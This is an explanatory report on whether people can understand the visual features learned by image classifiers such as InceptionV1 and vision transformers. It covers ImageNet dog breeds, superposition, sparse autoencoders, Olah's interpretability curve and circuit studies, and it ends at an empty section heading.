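# Can people understand the visual features that neural networks learn?

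## What does it mean to understand a feature of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "school bus" or "pug", to a photograph. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the right labels come out, without anyone writing rules for what a pug looks like. In the process, the network develops internal detectors for patterns, called features, that help to sort the pictures. Some features are as simple as a curved line, while others are much harder to recognise. Whether people can understand them is a question for interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

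### From pixels to class scores

This field has studied InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier also called GoogLeNet, more than any other network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) describes its arithmetic layer by layer. The input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 64 filters across the photograph, each covering a window of 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values in the window by the filter's weights and adds up the results. This produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers, one map per filter. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, and the network replaces negative sums with zeros along the way. The maps become smaller and more numerous, until the last stage has 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 numbers. The network averages each of these maps down to one number,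 computes 1,000 weighted sums of the averages (one per class) and rescales the sums into probabilities.

Networks that slide filters are called convolutional networks. Each map is one output channel, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) follows the common practice of treating each channel as one unit. The numbers in the map are the unit's activations, which measure how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image. Researchers usually average them to get a single number for the whole image.

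Many newer models are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and in the base version of the model each patch becomes a list of 768 numbers. An operation called attention then updates each patch's list using the lists for all the others. This lets the network combine information from the whole picture from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter uses only a small neighbourhood. The network also processes one extra list alongside the patches and computes the class scores from its final state. The vision foundation models discussed later in this report, such as CLIP and DINOv2, use this design. They are general-purpose networks pretrained on very large image collections.

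### ImageNet and its dogs

Nearly all the evidence on human understanding of visual features involves ImageNet. The full database covers more than 20,000 categories, but practitioners usually use "ImageNet" to mean the data for a 2012 competition (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). That set has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

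The classes are an odd selection. Three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), while 118 are breeds of dog by Hardt and Recht's count, which leaves out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds. For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine-grained distinctions between similar categories. Some of these breeds are very similar. Szegedy and colleagues printed a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog to show why labelling such pictures may take an expert, and the class list in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) has separate entries for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier.

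A network that has to distinguish 118 dog breeds needs internal detectors for the visual differences between them. Few people have ever needed to make those distinctions, so dog breeds are a good test of whether people can understand the features a network learns.

### Units, features and directions

Some units come close to standing for a single feature, but others are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated patterns. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one such unit in *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share.

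For this reason researchers define a feature more broadly than as a single unit. Olah and colleagues define it as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If *h* is the list of activations in the layer and *v* is the list of weights, the feature's activation is *v·h*, the sum of each activation times its weight. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

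Directions also explain how a network can hold more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small artificial networks. Take a layer with two units and three features. Three directions at right angles do not fit in a plane, but three directions 120 degrees apart do. Suppose that only the second feature is present, at strength 1. A readout along the first direction gives −0.5, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zeros removes this error. If the second and third features are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. Most visual features are rare, and few photographs contain both a terrier and a traffic light. But every unit now carries a mixture of features. Units can also carry mixtures when the features are at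 right angles to one another, because those directions may not line up with the units, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

To undo the mixing, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature corresponds to one pattern. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries of 7,680 features each for layers of 768 units, and allowed only 38 features to be active in any one patch.

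### Pictures of what activates a feature

A feature has no label, so people have to work out from pictures what it responds to. Natural exemplars are the real images that activate it most strongly. Researchers find them by running a large image collection through the network and sorting the images by how strongly they activate the feature. People can easily recognize what these images show, but the images also contain things the feature doesn't respond to. For example, the exemplars for a feature that responds to ears will also show many noses.

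Feature visualization generates an image instead of searching for one. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to activate the feature as strongly as possible. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation or because of the constraints that keep the image from turning into noise.

A heatmap is a colour overlay on a photograph that marks where a feature is active, or which regions contribute most to its activation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) compares heatmaps with masks, which hide every patch where the feature is inactive.

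### Five things that "understanding" can mean

People use the phrase "understanding a feature" for at least five different accomplishments. The sections below treat them separately because a person can manage one and fail at another. A hypothetical unit helps show the differences. It activates strongly on the small, folded ear of a Norfolk terrier, weakly on the long, hanging ear of a spaniel, and hardly at all on the upright ear of a Norwich terrier, a breed otherwise very like the Norfolk. Such a unit is plausible, since Olah and colleagues list floppy-ear detectors among the features of InceptionV1's later layers.

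Understanding a feature can mean being able to predict when it activates, which is usually tested with a forced-choice task. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do, then asked which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing scores 50%. For the ear detector, the strongly activating images might be Norfolk terriers and the others lorries and beaches. If the new photographs show a terrier and a lorry, almost anyone will correctly choose the terrier, even without having noticed its ears. The same person may do no better than chance when choosing between a Norfolk and a Norwich terrier. A score on this task therefore means little unless we know how similar the two new photographs were.

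Another problem is that people can get the answer by elimination. Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy was still 60.0% for units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants beat chance because they could still see what the unit did not respond to. The margins are modest, but they differ between the two networks, so raw scores for different models are not directly comparable.

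Understanding a feature can mean being able to point to where it activates in an image, which Colin and colleagues call localizability. A participant studies a feature's exemplars, heatmaps and visualization, then sees a new photograph and clicks where they expect the feature to be active. The click is scored using a heatmap of that photograph, and a click on a spot of average activation earns 0.5. Because the participant sees only one new photograph, they can't choose an answer by ruling out another image.

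Someone who has seen the heatmaps for the ear detector will click on the ear but may still not know what about the ear matters. It could be the fold, the texture of the fur, or the dark line where the flap meets the skull. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly objects that attribution methods, which trace a response under a given stimulus, leave open what the network is computing. Conversely, a participant who decides that the unit detects "Norfolk terriers" will predict its activation rather well but click in the middle of the dog's face.

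One way to understand a feature is to be able to name it, or put the pattern into words. Colin and colleagues call this semanticity. They asked participants for short written descriptions, and scored each one by how well it matched the image regions that activate the feature and by how closely different participants agreed. They also asked people how confident they were, and found that participants named some features confidently but wrongly.

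Wrong names are often nearly right. "Floppy ear" is a reasonable description of the imagined unit and would pass most forced-choice trials, but it wrongly implies that the unit responds equally to spaniels and Norfolk terriers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a real unit that, judging from a single synthetic image, seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of images pointed to fur texture, and the unit's exemplars included a spoon of about the right colour. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) treats describing and predicting as separate tasks. One prompt requests a one-sentence description of a feature, and another supplies an explanation and asks which of two images activates the feature more. Naming is the only one of the five that strictly requires language, and a feature may fail it because no short phrase describes it.

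**Tracing how the weights compute it.** Everything so far concerns input images and the activations they produce. Tracing means examining the arithmetic in between. Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors. The weights that connect an early, cruder curve detector to a later one form a 5 by 5 grid, with the positive weights lying along a curve. The later unit thus adds up evidence for short stretches of curve at each point where the full curve should pass, while earlier detectors for the opposite orientation lower its activation. To check this account, the researchers set the weights by hand to match it and got units that behaved much like the originals.

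For the ear detector, one would hope to find positive weights from units that detect wiry fur and a downward fold, and negative weights from a unit that detects pointed tips. But as Olah states explicitly in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the weights make sense only to someone who already understands the units they connect. Tracing a feature back through the network therefore depends on naming the units in each layer, and one unreadable layer can block it.

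Shi and colleagues point out that a feature people can describe well need not play any part in the network's decisions. For example, a person could accurately name a feature that detects ears even if the network tells two terrier breeds apart by their coats. In their grading of evidence, a claim to explain the network's computation therefore requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature and measures what happens to the output.

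A person might also learn to see what the network detects, well enough to sort new dogs without its help. This takes more than a description. Someone who has read that a Norfolk terrier's ears fold over will do well on a clear portrait, but may fail to recognize the breed when the dog is running, wet or facing away. Learning to make such distinctions can take a lot of work. To label 40,000 images consistently for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) wrote a 400-page guide to the fine-grained class distinctions. For the hardest cases among the 118 dog breeds, they consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience.

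A judge who can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier at a glance might still know nothing about the unit. It may respond as strongly to a folded ear on a kitten, or to the turned-down corner of a brown envelope, as to a Norfolk's folded ear, and experience with terriers would not lead anyone to expect that.

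## Why might features become stranger as models improve?

Features may become harder to understand as classifiers become more accurate, if better classifiers rely on more distinctions that few people learn to make, like those between dog breeds. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team until late 2020, sketched this idea as a curve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on many exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

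### The curve and the reasons for it

The curve plots how well people can understand a model against how capable the model is. It starts high, falls, rises to a peak at about human-level performance, and then falls again.

Models such as linear regression come first. Linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. If a regression predicts house prices and its coefficient for floor area is 2,000 dollars per square metre, anyone can see that each extra square metre adds 2,000 dollars to the predicted price.

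Small neural networks are in the valley. According to Hubinger, Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly match those concepts. For example, a network with no room for a proper dog-head detector might use a blend of brown fur, green lawn and dark round spots. That blend would sort many dog photographs correctly, but nobody could describe it neatly. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah added that weak models tangle separate things together, and that polysemantic units are probably part of the problem.

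Stronger networks can express the right concepts, so the concepts become crisper, meaning that each picks out something definite. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate network from 2012. He expected this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human performance.

Beyond that point, Hubinger wrote, concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien". An alien abstraction is well defined and useful to the model, but it matches no concept that people already have. The idea appeared earlier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which Olah co-wrote. The article distinguished alien abstractions from patterns that merely lack a name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. People recognize that pattern by sight, even though English has no good word for it. An alien abstraction would be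 unfamiliar to them as well as unnamed.

Hubinger's post offers little argument for this last part of the curve. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, gives three reasons to expect it. First, there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way reflects human needs and brains. Second, other abstractions may work better for a model's task. Third, reality may be very different from everyday concepts, in which case a model that predicts it better will tend to move away from them.

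### Effort before impossibility

One commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go, would fall on the curve. Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players don't have or anticipate, and added that the same is true of ordinary vision models until someone spends a lot of time on them. For example, Olah had studied ImageNet classifiers and learned "more than I ever needed to" about the features that tell different dogs apart.

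Olah also expected that, on the falling part of the curve, features would take "more and more effort to understand" rather than suddenly become unreadable. They would still be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them. On this view, the dog features of an ordinary classifier are an early, mild case of alien abstractions, because few people have the concepts beforehand but a patient researcher can learn them.

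In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah again used dogs as an example of a narrow area in which models had already surpassed him and could still teach him something. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there could be "unthinkable thoughts", just as there are sounds people cannot hear. Bret Victor, who gave a talk on the subject, answered that tools can help people overcome such limits. People can't hear ultrasound, but with a microphone and an oscilloscope they can see it as a line. Olah hoped that interpretability tools could similarly help people understand alien abstractions, but accepted that there may be a threshold past which people can't understand a model at all. He said that where this threshold lies is an empirical question.

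Hubinger was more optimistic, arguing in a passage marked as personal opinion that the decline results only from relying on a human overseer. An "amplified" overseer, roughly a person working with help from AI systems, might keep understanding high or even continue to increase it. Olah called automation a good fallback but not his favourite option, partly as a matter of taste and partly because he worried about combining two immature sets of ideas.

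### How much evidence supports the curve?

There is little evidence for the rising part of the curve and even less for the decline. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a 2022 forum discussion, Olah asked people not to take the graph "too seriously". He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition. He did think there was a real trend in some cases, and listed what he had seen:

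- A model that classifies handwritten digits directly from their pixels is easy to understand.
- Adding one intermediate layer makes it very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks trained on digits or on small photographs are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still.

Olah described these observations as qualitative and unsystematic. They also stop at a network from 2014, so they are evidence about the valley and the climb out of it, but not about the decline. The evidence for the climb comes largely from InceptionV1, which may be unusual. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used that network because its units seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons that were still being investigated.

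The climb also has several possible explanations, and Olah suspected a mixture of them. Besides limited capacity, he suggested overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. ImageNet is harder and more varied than a set of handwritten digits, so networks trained on it may overfit less. The later networks may also have less superposition. Overfitting and superposition could interact, because memorised details are rare and therefore easier to store in superposition. Or the whole trend could be specific to vision models, or to the few that Olah had studied.

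The choice between these explanations matters for predictions about newer models. If varied training data made features crisp, a larger network trained on the same data would not necessarily have crisper ones. In a paper by Jacob Hilton, features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. Olah called this perhaps the most rigorous result in this area, and it fits the training-data explanation at least as well as the original one. Language models are another reason for caution. In the forum discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that the smallest language models, which have one layer, are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found for images.

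### Can people recover the concepts a model uses?

Daniel Filan raised a different problem in a review of Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared. Even if a model uses concepts that people would easily understand, people may not be able to find those concepts by inspecting the model. Human brains contain human concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also doubted that the concepts of image classifiers are as human as they look. Feature visualization produces bizarre pictures when it is loosely constrained, which suggested to Filan that researchers don't really know what the units represent.

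Filan also did not expect the approach of Olah's team to scale. The team had by then published detailed work on the inside of InceptionV1, but they had done it by inspecting units and weights by hand. Go was a discouraging precedent. Players had learned a lot from the moves strong programs choose and the winning chances the programs assign to them, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

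Olah had answered a more general form of this doubt in the comments on the original post. He wrote that critics tend to accept the progress on vision models but say the next kind of model will be different, for example because it is much larger or works with language. He found this reasonable and granted that progress might stall. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he warned against "moving the goal post" each time researchers succeed. His point about past pessimism is fair, but it doesn't show that people can understand the next kind of model.

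In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Repeated structure reduces the work. Many curve detectors, for example, are rotated copies of one another, so a researcher can understand them all at once, which had simplified the curve circuits by a factor of 50. But a model with 100 billion parameters is 2 million times as large as the 50,000-parameter circuit, so a 50-fold simplification would still leave a factor of 40,000. Olah also suggested studying larger structures inside networks and putting 1,000 people to work on the problem.

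### Do networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

Features might not become harder to understand if good models and people tend to settle on the same concepts. A related claim, called universality, is that different networks learn analogous features. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four architectures, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, and they seem to help a network find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Nobody had predicted them, but they turned out to be simple once researchers had worked out what they did, so an unfamiliar feature can still be understandable.

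The team called this evidence "anecdotal", and it covers only simple features from early layers. They also noted that two features can be highly correlated without being the same. For example, detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) summarises research in which models represent images more similarly as their benchmark performance improves. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this may happen because the models are all approaching an optimal representation of the physical world. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) compared pairs of large vision models and found that a few hundred shared features could reproduce 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models.

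Models could agree with each other but not with people. They could all converge on the same alien abstractions, and we should expect them to if the best representation of the world is not the human one. By contrast, the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world has features that lead almost any learning system, including the human mind, to similar concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts something like this for objects that people perceive directly. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so the essay predicts that features like these won't become harder to understand, but that those in physics and mathematics will. Dog breeds fall between these cases because anyone can see a terrier's ear, but most people don't know which details of it matter.

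The evidence for convergence is also disputed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Networks can also do the same task in different ways, as *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) found for language models that compare numbers.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can interpret what models share. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects through 162 vision models and used 50 dimensions to summarise how each model groups the photographs. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. For a sample of 1,059 dimensions, people looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each and judged whether these had an object or concept in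 common, a visual appearance, both or neither. They judged 78% of the least shared dimensions as "neither", compared with 4% of the most shared.

This supports both sides. The dimensions that models share are mostly readable, but the unreadable ones are not a minor part of the models, since the least shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's overall grouping of the photographs as the most shared ones. Some of the 78% may reflect the method, which can't recover features stored in superposition. The study also found no correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and how much it shared with the others, which counts against the idea that better models steadily converge, whether on human concepts or on alien ones. It provides little evidence about breeds, however, because its categories are everyday ones at the level of "dog".

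### Three predictions

To test the curve, researchers have to define human-level performance, and a single model can be above that level at some tasks and below it at others. A classifier might be worse than people at recognising a cup from an odd angle but better than nearly all of them at naming terriers. Its dog features could then be past the peak while its cup features are still short of it. Three predictions follow from the curve.

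1. Understanding improves up to human-level performance. On a forced-choice task, people should do better with features from a more accurate classifier than with features from a weaker one, as long as neither has overtaken them.

2. Understanding worsens after that. The decline should appear first where models have overtaken most people, so breed features should be harder than features for everyday objects, even within one network. The comparison is fair only if both sets of features are equally crisp, since people also do badly on features that are simply muddled.

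3. The decline appears as a cost in effort before understanding becomes impossible. People who fail after seeing a few example images should succeed with more examples, better tools or longer practice, and the amount they need should grow as models improve. A low score after five minutes fits a difficult feature and an incomprehensible one equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track how scores change as people keep studying.

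## What has close study of one network shown about its dog features?

From 2017 to 2021, researchers at Google and later OpenAI examined InceptionV1 unit by unit and published their findings in the online journal *Distill*. Their work is the best case so far that people can understand the features of an image classifier. They found dog features that anyone can recognise, such as heads and floppy ears, and worked out from the weights how the network detects a dog's head whichever way it faces. They did not explain in comparable detail how it distinguishes similar breeds.

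### Floppy ears and pointed ears

By 2018 the group had found ear detectors and wanted to know how much they affected the network's answers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a unit's contribution to a class by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score rises as that activation increases. For example, if an ear detector has an activation of 3, and raising it by 1 would add 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its contribution is 1.5. This is an approximation, because the rate can change with the activation.

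When InceptionV1 detects a floppy ear, it gives a higher probability to "Labrador retriever" or "beagle", according to the announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The network has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ slightly in the droopiness and length of the ears that activate them, and in what surrounds the ear. The label "floppy ear" leaves out these differences, which could help to separate breeds.

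It is less clear whether the differences between the floppy-ear detectors separate breeds. The article describes these differences based on how the detectors look and doesn't report how each one responds to ears of known length. One of its examples compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat", and almost any floppy-ear detector would help with that choice. Labradors and beagles both have floppy ears, so the network needs either the finer differences or something else, such as the coat, to tell them apart.

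A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to map whole layers. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They then used a program to arrange these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell and generated an image to match each average.

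The maps show categories separating from one layer to the next. One middle layer has a vague area for mammals in general. In the following layer, animals and people are separate, and later layers divide them further. The researchers also made maps for single classes. In the map for "red fox", Carter (2019) noted pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and wooded or snowy backgrounds. Ear shape is thus part of the evidence for both a fox and a Labrador. The article compares pairs such as fireboat and streetcar side by side, but no two breeds of dog.

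These maps led to testable predictions. In the map for "great white shark", the researchers noticed something resembling a baseball, and suspected that one detector responds both to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. As a control, they used patches of random noise to check that the patches weren't simply covering up the original object. The researchers chose the class comparisons by hand and warned that many comparisons reveal no such patch, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well they understood the network as a whole.

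### How the network detects a dog's head

The most detailed finding about dogs came in 2020, when the group moved from studying single units to studying circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues described a circuit ending in units that respond to dogs' heads facing either left or right.

They first had to show that such units detect heads. In a talk the same year, Olah asked how anyone could know that a supposed head detector wasn't a snout detector with a large window, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. The photographs that activate it would look much the same in each case. Feature visualization helped, because the generated image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head.

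The circuit spans four layers. For three of them, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights connect the two, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activation of right-facing units, and vice versa. In the last step, the network combines both pathways in units that respond to heads facing either direction.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows what the negative weights do. Suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 5 and the evidence for a right-facing head is 2, and each unit subtracts the other side's evidence from its own. The left-facing unit gets 3. The right-facing unit gets −3, which the network replaces with 0. The final unit adds the two and gets 3. If the evidence for both directions is equal, say 4 and 4, all three units get 0. The final unit therefore responds to either direction, but much less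 to a mixture of both. The real circuit only partly behaves this way.

The weights also depend on position. Some units in the circuit detect a head together with a neck. Each connection is a small grid of weights covering different positions, so researchers can see that a head raises such a unit's activation only when it is on the correct side of the neck. In the final units, the positive weights for left-facing heads extend from the centre of the window in one direction and those for right-facing heads extend in the other, so that the snouts of both meet at the same point.

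Example images could not have revealed this. The photographs that most strongly activate the final unit would show dogs facing both ways, but so would those for a much cruder detector that ignored direction and added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found something more elaborate. Photographs of left-facing dogs also cannot show whether a right-facing head lowers a unit's activation or has no effect on it, whereas a negative weight shows that it lowers the activation.

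An account based on weights also predicts the effects of changing the network. Olah reported that removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which is good evidence that the network uses the pathway. But the account is incomplete, since parts of the head also influence the final units through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. It explains how the network can ignore the direction a dog faces, which helps it recognise every breed but doesn't help it tell breeds apart.

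### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The group tested its understanding most strictly on a much simpler feature. One early layer of InceptionV1 has a family of ten units that detect curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated photographs and found that as one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, some of which activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The family left gaps at a few orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find further detectors that filled these gaps.

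Even these units were sometimes hard to check by eye. Nick Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a curve at one unit's orientation, without seeing the unit's activations. Most of the images he labelled as clear curves activated the unit strongly. But clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the unit's average activation. Many images in which he saw no suitable curve also activated it.

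When the researchers traced which earlier units had caused these activations, they found that many of the images contained faint curves he had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun seeing afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. *Curve Detectors* concludes that in such cases the unit seems to be "a superhuman curve detector". So a person can understand a feature and still be worse than the network at spotting it.

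For the harder test, Olah's team built the detectors from scratch. They wrote a short Python program that set the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. They then showed drawn curves of many sizes and orientations to the hand-built and trained networks. Across this range, the hand-built units approximated the learned ones, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Curve Circuits*.

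Building a working curve detector by hand is much stronger evidence than describing one correctly. A description such as "detects curves" can leave out how the unit avoids responding to straight lines or corners. Writing the weights requires specifying all of that, and any mistake will show up in the activations. The result shows that the researchers' account is enough to produce a working curve detector, but not that it covers everything in the original, which also has many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Those weights might hardly matter, or they might matter for photographs in ways that drawings of single curves cannot reveal. The hand-built network also stops at curve detectors, several layers before the units that detect dogs' ears.

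### What the studies left unexplained

To fully explain how InceptionV1 tells a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, researchers would need to find which of its many dog units respond differently to the two breeds and trace each one back to simpler features. The final step would be easy to interpret because each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's averages, but it is hard to know what the units in that sum detect.

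The network's choices between similar breeds may be especially hard to understand, because it may combine many small clues. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that a person would need hours to go through the many channels that each slightly affect the output. Ignoring these channels probably does little harm when the choice is between a Labrador and a cat, but they could decide a choice between two terriers.

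Polysemantic units, like the one for cats and cars described earlier, were another obstacle. A researcher can list the patterns that activate such a unit, but its several meanings make the weights much harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues considered this a major challenge for the whole approach.

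The dog units themselves have this problem. In one of the later layers, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. This is a case of superposition. Anyone who traces a dog breed back through one of these units will also find car-related connections, and can't tell from a single weight whether it belongs to the dog feature or the car feature.

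### How much work it took

Olah reported in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 "quite well", or 30%. They understood about 80% of the units in the early layers, so most of the units they didn't understand must be in the later layers, where the network separates dog breeds. The count is the team's own judgement, based on several kinds of evidence but no fixed test that a unit had to pass.

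Olah and colleagues estimate that studying individual units has taken thousands of hours. The total is hard to predict. For example, the researchers expected to need a week for the ten curve detectors, which make up about 0.1% of the network, but they spent months and decided that a complete investigation would fill a book. Work on these detectors began in mid-2018, and *Curve Circuits* appeared in January 2021.

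If each family of ten units took one person three months to study, the 7,000 units that the team did not yet understand would take that person 175 years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the curve detectors were a test case and some of the time went into inventing methods that work on other units. Studying units in families also saves effort. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such detectors in one layer, and understanding one gives a researcher a good start on the other fourteen.

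A rough understanding also takes far less time than a thorough one. *Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers grasped the basics of the curve family at first glance, and that example images and a visualization usually reveal a family's main function within seconds. The researchers spent months finding out whether that first impression was right, how far it held and how the weights produced the behavior. Their first impression of the curve detectors was good. A first impression is less likely to be enough for breed features, because people see "floppy ear" at a glance and the useful information may be in the ear's exact length or droop.

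### Circuits in vision transformers

Researchers have since automated much of the tracing. The most extensive example in a vision transformer is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studied a standard classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that a transformer keeps for each image patch at each layer, then estimated how strongly each feature influences features in the next layer.

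To explain an answer, their program works backwards from the last layer. It picks the few features there that contribute most to the class, then the features in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on to the first layer. This takes seconds per image. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early part of the circuit consists of features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in the middle, followed by features for round fruit and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths.

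The researchers still had to label the features by hand. They labelled 6,600, 200 for each layer they studied in each of the three models. One feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. People generally found features easier to interpret in the early and late layers than in the middle, where some represented things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The researchers could often work these out, but it took a lot of thought.

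In the standard transformer, colour contrasts feed into line detectors, lines feed into curve detectors, and these combine into more complex curve detectors. InceptionV1 has a similar sequence, even though its design is very different. So at least some of what researchers learned by studying one old network by hand also applies to newer ones.

The study checked its circuits with a measure called faithfulness. Let *m* be the score for the correct class, relative to the average class. Then

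faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with everything − *m* with nothing).

If the score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 9 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the results on 1,500 ImageNet photographs were:

| Model | Circuits of SAE features | Circuits of single units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 94.1% | 61.4% |
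| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% |

High faithfulness means that the chosen features are nearly enough to produce the answer, but not that the links between them fully explain how the network computes it. When the researchers removed a circuit's features from one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by only about 54% on average, so much of their input must come from elsewhere.

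The circuits are still accurate enough to be useful. The standard transformer had learned to associate graffiti with the class "freight car", and the researchers corrected this by removing the graffiti feature. They made similar corrections for six other classes. The model became better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that contain only the misleading cue, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

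Compared with the study of the dog-head circuit, this approach covers far more of the network in less detail. It bypasses the attention step, through which patches exchange information, and captures its effects only indirectly. It also averages each feature over all the patches of an image, so the resulting circuit would not show that a head has to be on a particular side of a neck unless a separate feature encoded the position. The 2026 study *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* has a similar emphasis. It measured how much accuracy a few hundred shared features preserve, rather than reading the computation off the weights.

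### Has anyone explained a whole network?

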